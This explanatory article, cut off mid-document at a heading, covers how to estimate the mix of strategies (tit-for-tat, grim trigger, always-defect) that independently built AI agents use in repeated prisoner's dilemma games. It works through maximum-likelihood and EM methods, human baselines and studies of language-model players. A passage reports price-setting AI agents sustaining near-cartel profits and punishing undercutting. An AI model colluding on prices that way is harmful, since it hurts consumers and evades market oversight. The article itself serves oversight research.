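# Inferring the strategy mix of independently built AI agents

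## What a strategy mix is, and why a cooperation rate does not reveal it

When agents interact repeatedly, some may always cooperate, some may never cooperate, and others may reciprocate. The strategy mix of a population is the share of its members that follows each of these rules. Experimental economists estimate these shares for people from records of laboratory games. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that pursue a goal over many steps by acting on websites, accounts or files. Agents deployed by different companies and individuals interact when, for example, one buys a service from another or two set prices in the same market. The outcomes depend on the strategy mix, but nobody publishes it, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it.

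### The game

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each earns the reward R, and if both defect, each earns the punishment payoff P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T and the cooperator earns the "sucker's" payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many papers, including *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add the condition 2R > T + S, which excludes games where two players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

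In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played either against the language model GPT-5.2 or against each other, with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Against a cooperator, a player earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player earns 17 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore always earns more within a single round, but two defectors earn only 17 each, while two cooperators earn 30 each.

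Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. In this experiment each round led to another with a continuation probability δ of 0.8, so a supergame (one complete repeated game between the same partners) had an expected length of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds. If a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and never again after it, cooperating earns 30 in every round, while defecting earns 37 once and 17 from then on. When each later round is weighted by the probability that it happens, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35. The experiment's δ is well above this threshold, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so knowing the rules and payoffs is not enough to predict how the players will play.

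### Strategies, trembles and mixes

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of play. An agent that has only met cooperators therefore still has a strategy for dealing with defectors, though its record may contain no evidence of it.

Many of the best-known strategies depend only on the previous round. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) writes such a memory-one strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own action first). A complete description also includes the opening move, which matters a good deal in a five-round game. The table shows what each strategy does against a partner who plays C D C C D C C.

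| Strategy | Rule | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Its seven actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | C C C C C C C |
| ALLD | Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | D D D D D D D |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last action | 1, 0, 1, 0 | C C D C C D C |
| Generous TFT | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability x | 1, x, 1, x | As TFT, with a chance x of C in rounds 3 and 6 |
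| GRIM (grim trigger) | Cooperate until someone defects, then defect to the end | 1, 0, 0, 0 | C C D D D D D |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | Cooperate first, repeat the last action after R or T, change it after P or S | 1, 0, 0, 1 | C C D D D C C |
| T2 | Cooperate, answer a defection with two rounds of defection, then cooperate again | Needs a longer memory | C C D D C D D |
| Coin-flipper | Cooperate half the time, at random | ½, ½, ½, ½ | For example D C C D C D D |

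GRIM, WSLS and T2 behave identically here for the first four rounds, so you could not tell them apart from a record that stopped there. The table also doesn't include every possible strategy. A rule that looks back n rounds needs 4ⁿ probabilities, or 16 for two rounds, and *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy, CAPRI, that looks back three rounds.

Real players rarely follow any of these rules to the letter. A tremble is a departure from the strategy's prescribed action that the researcher treats as random error, and Anwar and Georgalos assume that a player trembles in each round with some fixed probability γ. Small errors can have large effects. If one of two TFT players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the pair keeps trading defections until another mistake interrupts them. (The four numbers for GRIM in the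 table also presuppose error-free play: a GRIM player that cooperated by mistake during its punishment phase could land back in CC, and a true GRIM player would go on defecting.)

The strategy mix is then a list of shares that add up to one, such as 60% TFT and 40% ALLD.

### Three populations that cooperate half the time

Very different strategy mixes can produce the same cooperation rate, the fraction of all actions that are C. The rate is still the obvious thing to measure, because you can compute it easily and without a theory of what the agents are doing.

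Three populations with different strategy mixes can all cooperate about half the time. Suppose each population is large, and its members meet at random and play games without errors that are long enough for the first round to have almost no effect on the cooperation rate. The first population is half ALLC and half ALLD, so half of all actions are cooperative. The second is 71% TFT and 29% ALLD. A TFT agent keeps cooperating only if its partner is also TFT, so the cooperation rate is the probability that both players are TFT, which is 0.71², or about 0.5. The third consists entirely of coin-flippers, which also cooperate half the time.

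If more ALLD agents join each population until the newcomers make up a fifth of it, cooperation in the first and third populations falls in proportion, to 40%, because no agent there reacts to the newcomers. In the second, the TFT agents' share drops from 71% to about 57%, and the cooperation rate is the square of that share, about 32%. One can also use the payoffs from Anwar and Georgalos's experiment to calculate what each agent earns per round.

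| Original population | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | A newcomer earns | The others earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ALLC, 50% ALLD | 50% | 40% | 25 | ALLC 12, original ALLD 25 |
| 71% TFT, 29% ALLD | 50% | 32% | 17 | TFT 24.4, original ALLD 17 |
| 100% coin-flippers | 50% | 40% | 25 | 18.5 |

The second population is the only one in which defecting does not earn more, yet an overseer who watched only the cooperation rate would worry most about it, because the rate fell furthest there. If operators copy whatever earns most, TFT and cooperation recover in the second population, while ALLD spreads through the other two. Even after the shock, the first and third populations have the same cooperation rate and the same earnings for newcomers, but the earnings of their original members differ. Each ALLC agent drops from 15 to 12 per round and each original ALLD agent from 27 to 25,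 whereas every coin-flipper drops from 21 to 18.5.

These results depend partly on the simplifying assumptions. If games last five rounds on average, a defector's one-off gain of 37 against a TFT agent is no longer negligible, and in a population of only TFT and ALLD agents, TFT does better only while its share exceeds about 27%. Allowing occasional mistakes (trembles) adds a fourth population to the list, because a population of only TFT agents also ends up cooperating half the time if its games go on long enough, however rare the mistakes.

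A population like the second one appears in real data. When the participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment played GPT-5.2 without a chat option, they cooperated in 49% of rounds. An estimated 40% or so always defected, and GRIM was the other main strategy. The exact shares are uncertain, because the estimate used short histories from 54 people and allowed for only six strategies, but this was not a population of coin-flippers.

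A match in overall cooperation can be misleading with AI players too. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models play a networked prisoner's dilemma that people had already played, and chose from nine models the one whose overall cooperation was closest to theirs. Groups of agents running this model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling-off. But on a regular grid, where each player had four neighbours, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents (standard deviation 0.07) than among the people (0.17), and the agents also responded differently to their neighbours' previous moves.

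### What to count

We have to decide what counts as one member of a population before we can say that 29% of it uses a strategy. In a laboratory each member is a person, but the choice is less obvious with AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model, a harness (the software that runs its cycle of planning, acting and observing) and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. The base model is the trained model on its own. The agent is that model together with its prompt, tools, memory and settings, and the operator is whoever chooses these and puts the agent to work. One specification can run as many separate instances, each with its own context.

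Both the model and the attitude requested of it affect how a strategy behaves. *Not a Monolith* (2026) compares executable strategies that models from four Chinese AI laboratories generated when asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Cooperative and neutral strategies almost always cooperated with one another, whichever laboratory's model they came from. The aggressive strategies differed by model. Those from Qwen3-Max never cooperated, while those from GLM-5.1 cooperated 28% of the time even against other aggressive strategies. Neither the requested attitude nor the model is therefore enough on its own to identify a strategy.

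Here, agents are independently built when different parties choose their models, prompts and tools, and none controls the others' choices. Agents share an environment when one agent's actions affect what others earn or can do, as in a marketplace or on a common platform. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open settings with no central authority. The inference problem arises mainly in the last two, because an organisation that governs every agent can look up how it configured them.

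Independently built agents may share the same base model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families; nine let the user choose among providers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) points out that agents with the same model may use the same module to make their decisions, which would cast doubt on the usual game-theoretic assumption that players decide independently.

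### Who wants the estimate

Platform designers perhaps have the most direct use for it. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde considers a designer who cannot control the agents' goals but can change the terms on which they interact, for example by showing agents a partner's past behaviour (reputation), letting them delegate their choice to a third party (mediation), or letting them agree on payments that depend on what each does (contracting). In tests with six language models in equal shares, on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for the cooperative outcome, the average was 0.072 with no such arrangement. The better of two reputation systems reached 0.321, plain repetition 0.587, mediation 0.695 and contracting 0.801. But the ranking depends on the mix. When Tewolde and his collaborators let the better-earning models grow more common, repetition, mediation and contracting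 all ended above 0.99, so a designer would have had little reason to prefer one of the three on this measure. The three imaginary populations also show that the mix matters, because a reputation system works through agents that respond to a partner's record, and a population of ALLC and ALLD contains none.

Market overseers face the same problem with unwelcome cooperation. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices, some against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that undercut them. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of agent earned the same profits, close to those of a full cartel. Tran and Yu then forced one agent in a pair to cut its price by 10% for a single period. If the pair had trained against the price-copying rival, its partner did not react. Partners trained against the undercutting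 rival could match the cut in full, which made cheating unprofitable in four of nine training runs. An overseer could not distinguish an enforced cartel from high prices that nobody defends by looking at prices and profits alone, even though the two call for different remedies.

Developers must decide how their own agent treats strangers. To maximise its own payoff, the agent should defect in the first and third populations above, where defecting earns 27 per round before the newcomers arrive and steady cooperation earns 15. In the second population, TFT earns more than defecting, 26 against 17. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) builds this kind of inference into the agent itself. In each round, the agent picks a likely opponent strategy from a short menu, simulates how its own options would fare against it, and acts on the result.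 Developers cannot assume that other agents will reciprocate competently, because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents based on language models are not currently trained to handle strategic dealings with competing or adversarial agents.

### Ways of inferring the mix

Some researchers list candidate strategies and compute which shares make the recorded play most probable, usually with the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method (SFEM). Others describe or classify the behaviour itself. *CoopEval* (2026) reports how often each model took a given action after its partner's previous one, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) applies to language models a technique that trains classifiers to recognise ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS in noisy play. Researchers can also read the rule directly if an agent's program or its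 own statement sets one out, as the programs entered in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments did around 1980. The approaches differ on four questions. Does the candidate list contain the strategies that the agents use? Can the recorded play tell the candidates apart, given how long GRIM and WSLS may look the same? Does an AI agent have a stable strategy of its own, when a new prompt may change it and thousands of other agents may run on the same model? And do methods made for laboratory games, with two possible actions and known payoffs, work on deployed agents?

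## Estimating shares from a fixed list of strategies

A log of who met whom and what each side did in every round is enough to estimate how common each strategy is, if we list in advance the strategies the agents might be following. Economists call this structural estimation because it estimates the parameters of an explicit model of how the choices arose.

A structural estimate turns noisy records of play into population shares, each with a standard error. It needs no access to the agents' code, prompts or weights, which is useful when the agents belong to different companies. The shares can also be used to calculate how well each strategy would do against the mix, which a cooperation rate alone can't show. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, did this for people playing a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner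 gained between 3 and 8, depending on the version. Of the strategies in use, ALLD had the highest expected payoff when the partner gained 3 and the lowest when the partner gained 8. In the latter version, its expected payoff was 21.0 points, against 29.7 for the best strategy in use, yet an estimated 23% of players followed ALLD.

### From depth of reasoning to repeated play

The technique began with games that people play only once. Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, helped introduce the idea that a population contains several types of player who reason to different depths. Georganas, Healy and Weber describe such types by the number of times a player works out a best response before choosing. In *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), Stahl and Wilson ran an experiment with three-action games to detect five imperfectly rational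 types and one type with rational expectations. Because nobody can observe a person's type directly, they used a finite mixture model, in which each type has an unknown share of the population and its own probabilities of making each choice. The researcher then looks for the shares that best explain the choices people made.

A repeated game needs different types, because its players differ in how they react to one another over time. Dvorak (2023), in *stratEst*, reports that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette estimated such a mixture in a 2011 paper for six versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their candidate list had six strategies (ALLD, ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2), and ALLD and TFT accounted for most of the play. Their procedure, SFEM, is now standard for this game.

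Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber applied this method to a harder case. In their main experiments, a computer reversed each intended action with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own action had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so a partner's defection might have been an accident. In a later questionnaire, many participants said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. None of the usual candidate strategies does that, so the researchers extended the list to 20 strategies. Tit-for-2-tats (TF2T) defects only after two defections in a row, and tit-for-3-tats (TF3T) only after three. Grim2 and Grim3 are versions of GRIM that defect permanently, but only after two or three consecutive rounds in which either player defected. Fudenberg and colleagues call such strategies lenient, and they call a strategy forgiving if it returns to cooperation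 after punishing. The list also included opportunistic strategies such as D-TFT, which opens with a defection and then plays TFT.

### The likelihood of one agent's record

Take one agent and one candidate strategy. For each round, we look at everything that had happened so far and work out which action the strategy prescribes. The model then assumes that an agent following this strategy takes the prescribed action with probability b and trembles with probability 1 − b, independently in each round. If the record has n rounds and the agent's action matches the prescription in m of them, the probability of that record is

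L = bᵐ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

We use the partner's moves only as part of the history, so we don't need to model the partner. The history also includes the agent's own trembles. For example, once a GRIM player has defected by mistake, GRIM prescribes defection for the rest of the supergame.

Suppose that b = 0.9 and the partner plays C, D, C, C, C while the agent plays C, C, D, C, C. The candidate list contains four strategies.

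| Strategy | Prescribed actions | Matches | Likelihood | Posterior with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C D C C | 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 89% |
| ALLC | C C C C C | 4 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066 | 10% |
| GRIM | C C D D D | 3 | 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007 | 1% |
| ALLD | D D D D D | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The last column gives the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule. If we assume beforehand that the four strategies are equally likely, the posterior probability of TFT is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods, or 0.590/0.663.

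TFT and ALLC prescribe different actions only in round 3, where the agent's defection favors TFT by 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. The opening and the three rounds that followed cooperation by the agent's partner fit both strategies equally well. If the same agent produced the same record in a second supergame, we could multiply the likelihoods, and the posterior for TFT would rise to about 99%. The posterior also depends on which other strategies are on the list. Given the agent's actual moves before each round, WSLS prescribes C, C, D, D, C, so it fits the record as well as ALLC does. Adding it would cut TFT's posterior after the first supergame from 89% to 81%.

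Fudenberg and colleagues use the same model but express the tremble through a noise parameter γ, where the probability of a mistake is 1/(1 + e^(1/γ)). (This γ isn't a probability, unlike the γ in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment.) Their estimates of γ for the four main versions of the game lie between 0.43 and 0.50, so participants departed from their estimated strategies in roughly 9% to 12% of rounds, in addition to the reversals made by the computer. The b of 0.9 in the example is about right for people.

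### From one agent to a population

For an agent drawn at random from the population, we don't know which strategy applies. The probability of its record is a weighted average of the likelihoods, with the unknown shares as weights. Write pₖ for the share of strategy k and Lᵢₖ for the likelihood of agent i's record under that strategy. Agent i's record then has probability Σₖ pₖLᵢₖ. If the agents are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is

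ln L = Σᵢ ln(Σₖ pₖLᵢₖ).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of non-negative shares, adding up to one, that maximizes the likelihood. The tremble rate is usually also unknown, so researchers estimate it together with the shares.

There is no simple formula for the solution, because the sum over strategies sits inside the logarithm. The usual way round this is the expectation-maximisation algorithm. If we knew which strategy each agent followed, finding the shares would be a matter of counting, and if we knew the shares, we could work out how likely each agent was to follow each strategy. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations:

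1. Use the current shares as prior probabilities and compute each agent's posterior probability of following each strategy.
2. Set each strategy's new share to the average of its posterior probabilities over all agents, and re-estimate the tremble rate from the mismatches, weighted in the same way.

It stops when the log-likelihood has almost ceased to rise.

An example with ten agents shows how this differs from assigning each agent to its best-fitting strategy. Suppose all ten met the same partner as before, who played C, D, C, C, C. Five played C, C, D, C, C, which fits TFT perfectly. Three always defected and two always cooperated. We keep b at 0.9 and start each strategy's share at 25%.

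| | TFT | ALLC | GRIM | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After one pass | 46.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% | 27.0% |
| At the maximum | 54% | 16% | 0% | 30% |
| Counting best fits | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

The estimated share is higher than the count for TFT and lower for ALLC. With trembles in 10% of rounds, some TFT agents will fail to retaliate and look like ALLC, and some ALLC agents will defect in round 3 and look like TFT. Because TFT agents are more common, more of them are mistaken for ALLC than the reverse. If we also estimated the tremble rate b from these ten records, the shares would equal the counts, because every record fits one of the candidates perfectly and the best estimate of b is therefore zero.

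### How precise the shares are

A thousand rounds of play from ten agents provide plenty of information about those agents' behavior but come from only ten draws from the population, so the standard error has to be calculated with the agent as the unit of observation. Fudenberg and colleagues did this with a bootstrap. For each version of the game, they drew 100 samples of participants with replacement, keeping all of a participant's actions together. They then re-estimated the shares in each sample and used the standard deviation of those estimates as the standard error.

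Even if we knew every agent's strategy, an estimated share p among N agents would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). In the version where the partner gained 8 points, ALLD had an estimated share of 23% among 90 participants. The formula gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and the bootstrap gave 4, so nearly all the uncertainty about ALLD came from the limited number of people. TF2T had a similar share, 20%, but its standard error was 7 points where the formula gives 4.2, presumably because TF2T is easy to confuse with TF3T and the other lenient strategies on the list. Longer records could reduce this extra uncertainty, but only more participants would reduce the rest.

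To check that the procedure recovers a known mix, they also simulated 60 computer players with assigned strategies, in four supergames of 5 to 11 rounds. Every estimated share was within four percentage points of the true share. However, the test was easier than the real task because the candidate list contained every strategy in the simulation and the simulated players made almost no mistakes of their own, whereas real participants made them in about one round in ten. The simulated players' actions were still subject to the 1/8 reversals. Even under these favourable conditions, the researchers warn, the estimate may fail to detect strategies with a share below about 5%. This amount of data could therefore easily miss a small minority of exploitative agents on a platform.

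### What the software does

Until recently, anyone who wanted such an estimate had to write separate code to calculate the likelihood under each strategy. Dvorak's stratEst, a free R package, removes most of that work. The user describes a strategy as a finite-state automaton, in which the current state determines the probability of each action and the next state depends on what just happened. TFT needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. GRIM has the same two states but never leaves the defecting one, so it can keep responding to a defection from any number of rounds earlier.

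The data need one row per decision, recording the agent's identity, the supergame, the round, the agent's choice and the partner's choice. The package runs the expectation-maximisation algorithm from many random starting points. With the tremble rate fixed, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, but it may have several when the tremble rate and other features of the strategies are unknown. The user can have the package estimate a strategy's response probabilities or drop candidate strategies that add too little to the fit. Choices must be discrete. For more than two actions, Dvorak spreads the tremble evenly over all the actions that the strategy does not prescribe.

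An analyst can let the shares depend on characteristics of each agent, which seems especially useful for AI agents. In our case, these could include the agent's base model or the kind of operator that deployed it. The package estimates the shares and the effects of the characteristics together. Dvorak points out that classifying every agent first and then comparing the classifications across base models biases the estimated differences towards zero when the classification is noisy.

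By default, stratEst calculates standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood. This is quick, but the errors may be too small for shares close to 0% or 100%. For statistical tests, Dvorak recommends a bootstrap that resamples whole agents. He also advises users to simulate data from their own candidate list before fitting real data, to check whether the method can recover the shares.

### What the estimate takes for granted

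The method rests on four assumptions. The first is that the candidate list includes every strategy with a sizeable following. Each agent's posteriors always add up to 100% across the list, so an agent that follows an unlisted strategy is still counted under the listed ones, usually the one that most resembles its own.

SFEM also assumes that each agent keeps one strategy throughout the data. This lets us multiply likelihoods across supergames, which is one of the method's main advantages. For example, a participant might cooperate with cooperative partners in nine supergames, which fits both ALLC and GRIM, and then retaliate without end in the tenth. Under this assumption, the tenth supergame is evidence that the participant was playing GRIM in the other nine too. People do change their play as they learn, so Fudenberg and colleagues used only each session's last four supergames. Their results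 were similar when they assumed instead that participants chose a new strategy before every supergame. A deployed agent could violate the assumption if its operator changes the prompt or the base model halfway through the log.

The method assumes that trembles are independent from one round to the next. Its basic form also assumes that every strategy has the same tremble rate, but this matters less, since the estimated shares hardly changed when Fudenberg and colleagues let the rates differ. Independence is harder to defend when the player is a language model. A person whose attention slips in one round may not slip in the next, but a language model that misreads its record of the game may well misread it again as the record grows. The method then counts ten mistakes with a common cause as ten separate pieces of evidence against the strategy the agent is following.

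Finally, the agents have to be independent of one another, which is only approximately true even of people. In the experiments with a reversal rate of 1/8, participants opened with cooperation 72% of the time if their previous partner had done so, and 65% of the time if not. The problem could be much larger among AI agents, because most of the widely used ones run on models from three families. If a thousand agents on one base model all reciprocate because of that model's training, a bootstrap that treats them as a thousand separate draws will give a standard error that is far too small. Resampling whole families would be the obvious fix, but three families are too few for a useful bootstrap.

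### What people usually play

Estimates for human players provide a baseline, as long as one compares like with like. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, collected estimates from several experiments without imposed errors. The table gives a selection. The temptation is (T − R)/(R − P), the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, relative to what mutual cooperation earns over mutual defection. (In Anwar and Georgalos's game it is 0.54.)

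| Continuation probability | Temptation | ALLD | TFT | GRIM | ALLC | D-TFT | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.57 | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 2.57 | 66% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 3/4 | 2 | 64% | 15% | 7% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 1 | 30% | 40% | 21% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 0.09 | 0% | 55% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 41% |
| 7/8 | 2 | 18% | 27% | 43% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
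| 7/8 | 0.33 | 6% | 15% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 43% |

The human strategy mix clearly varies from game to game. The share of players using ALLD ranges from zero to nine in ten, and it shrinks as the temptation falls and the games get longer. An overseer who wanted to know whether AI agents defect more than people would have to compare them with people who had played with similar payoffs and a similar expected length.

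ALLD, TFT and GRIM together account for the majority of players in 15 of the 17 versions of the game that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare, and for at least 70% in 11 of them. WSLS does very well in evolutionary simulations but never has a sizeable share in these experiments. ALLC is also rare, except for the 24% in the last row, which comes from a session type with only 48 participants and has a standard error of 10 points.

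The split between TFT and GRIM is less reliable than their total, because two methods applied to the same game can give quite different splits. In six of the 17 versions, the shares come from asking participants to choose a strategy, which then played for them, rather than from fitting their actions. One of these versions had the same payoffs and continuation probability as the fifth row of the table. In that version, 35% of participants chose GRIM and 30% chose TFT, while the fitted shares in the table are 2% for GRIM and 55% for TFT. The participants and procedures differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. In the experiments that recorded both participants' chosen strategies and their round-by-round actions, estimates from the actions broadly matched the choices.

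Noise changes the mix more than the method does. When the computer reversed one action in eight, lenient strategies made up only 18% of the mix where the partner gained 3 points from cooperation, but between 60% and 63% in the three versions with larger gains. In all four main versions, ALLD still made up between 14% and 29%, and WSLS received no weight in any bootstrap sample. Fudenberg and colleagues also used their own longer list to re-estimate earlier experiments without noise. In those experiments, 76% of players followed strategies that depended on at most the previous round, compared with only 33% in the games with noise. An AI agent acting on unreliable reports of its counterparts' actions is in a situation more like the noisy experiments, so comparing it with laboratory games without noise could make its leniency look more unusual than it is.

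### An early application to language models

*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) was among the first papers to use SFEM on language models. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across conditions. Each model played 100 games per condition and was told to earn as many points as possible in the long run. The candidate strategies were ALLC, ALLD, TFT, D-TFT, GRIM, WSLS, a coin-flipper and random players with other rates of cooperation.

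Before the main experiment, the researchers asked the models questions about the rules, the history and the running totals, and revised the prompt until Llama 2 answered most of them correctly. They also tested how much of the history to show. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 began to defect consistently after five to ten rounds. With the whole history in its prompt, it then drifted back towards cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated all the time. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. No strategy on the candidate list behaves like the full-history version, and its later cooperation can't plausibly be a run of independent trembles. The base model was the same in both cases, and the difference came from the agent's memory setting. The main experiment used the ten-round window.

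| Model | Closest strategy | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GRIM, then ALLC once the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time | Near zero until the opponent cooperated 40% of the time, then a steep rise |
| GPT-3.5 | GRIM, then ALLC beyond about the same point | 20–40% against mostly defecting opponents, and below 100% even against constant cooperation |
| Llama 3 | GRIM throughout | Below 30% unless the opponent always cooperated, then nearly 100% |

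Fontana and colleagues gave each strategy a score between 0 and 1 in each game, then averaged the scores over games. Each score measures how closely a model's play resembled that strategy. The scores need not add up to one, and they are not population shares, although the method's name suggests that they should be. A high score for GRIM, for example, does not mean that a given percentage of agents played GRIM. The study used only one agent per model and ran it many times.

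The choice of opponent also limits how well the labels distinguish strategies. A random opponent that cooperates half the time will defect, on average, by the second round. GRIM and ALLD then prescribe the same action for the remaining 98 rounds, so only the opening rounds can separate them. The models rarely defected first, which supports GRIM, but this evidence comes from a small part of each game. Against an opponent that always cooperates, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and ALLC all cooperate in every round, so they can't be told apart.

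The models also had nothing to gain by cooperating. A random opponent doesn't respond to what the other player does, so defecting in every round earns the most, however often the opponent cooperates. Llama 3's behaviour, which Fontana and colleagues call exploitative, followed the instructions more closely than Llama 2's generosity did. The human results used for comparison came mostly from people playing one another, where a defection could provoke retaliation. The conclusion that the models were at least as cooperative as people therefore compares behaviour in two different situations.

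All three models are several generations old, and later work does not support the claim that language models are generally nicer than people. The six models in Tewolde's tests almost always defected unless repetition or another arrangement supported cooperation. Researchers have also applied the economists' tools to Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment used a much more recent language model, GPT-5.2, but the reported ALLD share is for the people who played against it.

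## Describing and classifying agents from their recorded behaviour

SFEM, the maximum-likelihood method, can only divide a population among strategies listed in advance. Behavioural methods start from the agents' recorded actions. We can count how often an agent cooperated after its partner defected without first deciding whether it plays TFT or GRIM, or treating its departures from a rule as random errors. Counting is also quick, since one pass through a log of a million rounds gives every agent a short profile. A trained classifier can label each new game as it ends. A platform could repeat the analysis every day, and anyone who doubted a result could check it against the log.

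### Profiles of conditional cooperation

A common profile gives the rates at which an agent cooperates after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the agent's own action. These four rates estimate the probabilities that define a memory-one strategy. To find the rate after CD, we take every round that followed one in which only the partner defected, and calculate the fraction in which the agent cooperated.

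In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) calculated these profiles for language models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Six tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten programmed strategies, including TFT, GRIM and WSLS. Every agent played every other, and after each round a match had a fixed 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending. These tournaments had five phases, and kinds of agent that scored well in one phase could gain copies in the next. The seventh tournament pitted three language models against a random player and a program called Bayesian, which guesses its opponent's strategy.

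All the language models were small or old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played in two tournaments. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in the rest, and Claude 3 Haiku joined them in the last one. The profiles below are therefore weak evidence of how the same developers' current models behave.

| Tournament and model | Overall cooperation | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
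| 10% chance of ending: GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| 10% chance of ending: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| 75% chance of ending: GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | No data | No data |
| 75% chance of ending: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, 10% chance: GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Final, 10% chance: Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
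| Final, 10% chance: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

Agents with the same cooperation rate can have different profiles. In the final, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku cooperated equally often, but after exploiting a partner, Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation about twice as often as GPT-4o mini did.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the profiles strategic fingerprints. In every tournament in the table, GPT-4o mini cooperated more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash after a round in which only the partner defected (CD). But GPT-4o mini's rate after CD was 15.5% in the ordinary tournament with a 10% chance of ending and 47.3% in the final, even though the payoffs and the chance of ending were the same and the prompt contained only the rules, that chance and the moves of the current match. A memory-one strategy would have produced roughly the same rate in both. Unless the difference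 is random, the model's response to a defection must also have depended on earlier rounds, which differed because the opponents did.

The Bayesian program is a clearer example, because we know how it works. It uses the whole match to pick the strategy its opponent is most likely following, then plays the best reply. In the final it cooperated after 48% of the rounds in which it had exploited its partner. That figure averages over matches in which the program had inferred different strategies for its opponent, but someone who saw only the profile might conclude that it chose at random after those rounds.

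Some entries also rest on very little data. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated 16.7% of the time after only its partner had defected. It retaliated five times in that situation, so the rate comes from just six of its 194 decisions. We have the least evidence of how agents respond to defection for the most cooperative ones.

The models also wrote a short rationale before each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros collected 31,949 of these. Claude 3 Haiku, itself one of the players, and a version of Gemini Flash coded a random tenth of them, so some of the rationales came from the coders' own model families. According to the labels both coders agreed on, the Gemini models mentioned the likely length of the match in 95% of rationales and the OpenAI models in 76%. This fits Gemini's switch to defection when matches became very short. The coders agreed less well on whether a rationale contained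 a model of the opponent, because one counted only explicit guesses about the opponent's strategy while the other counted any reasoning based on its past moves.

### Grouping similar profiles

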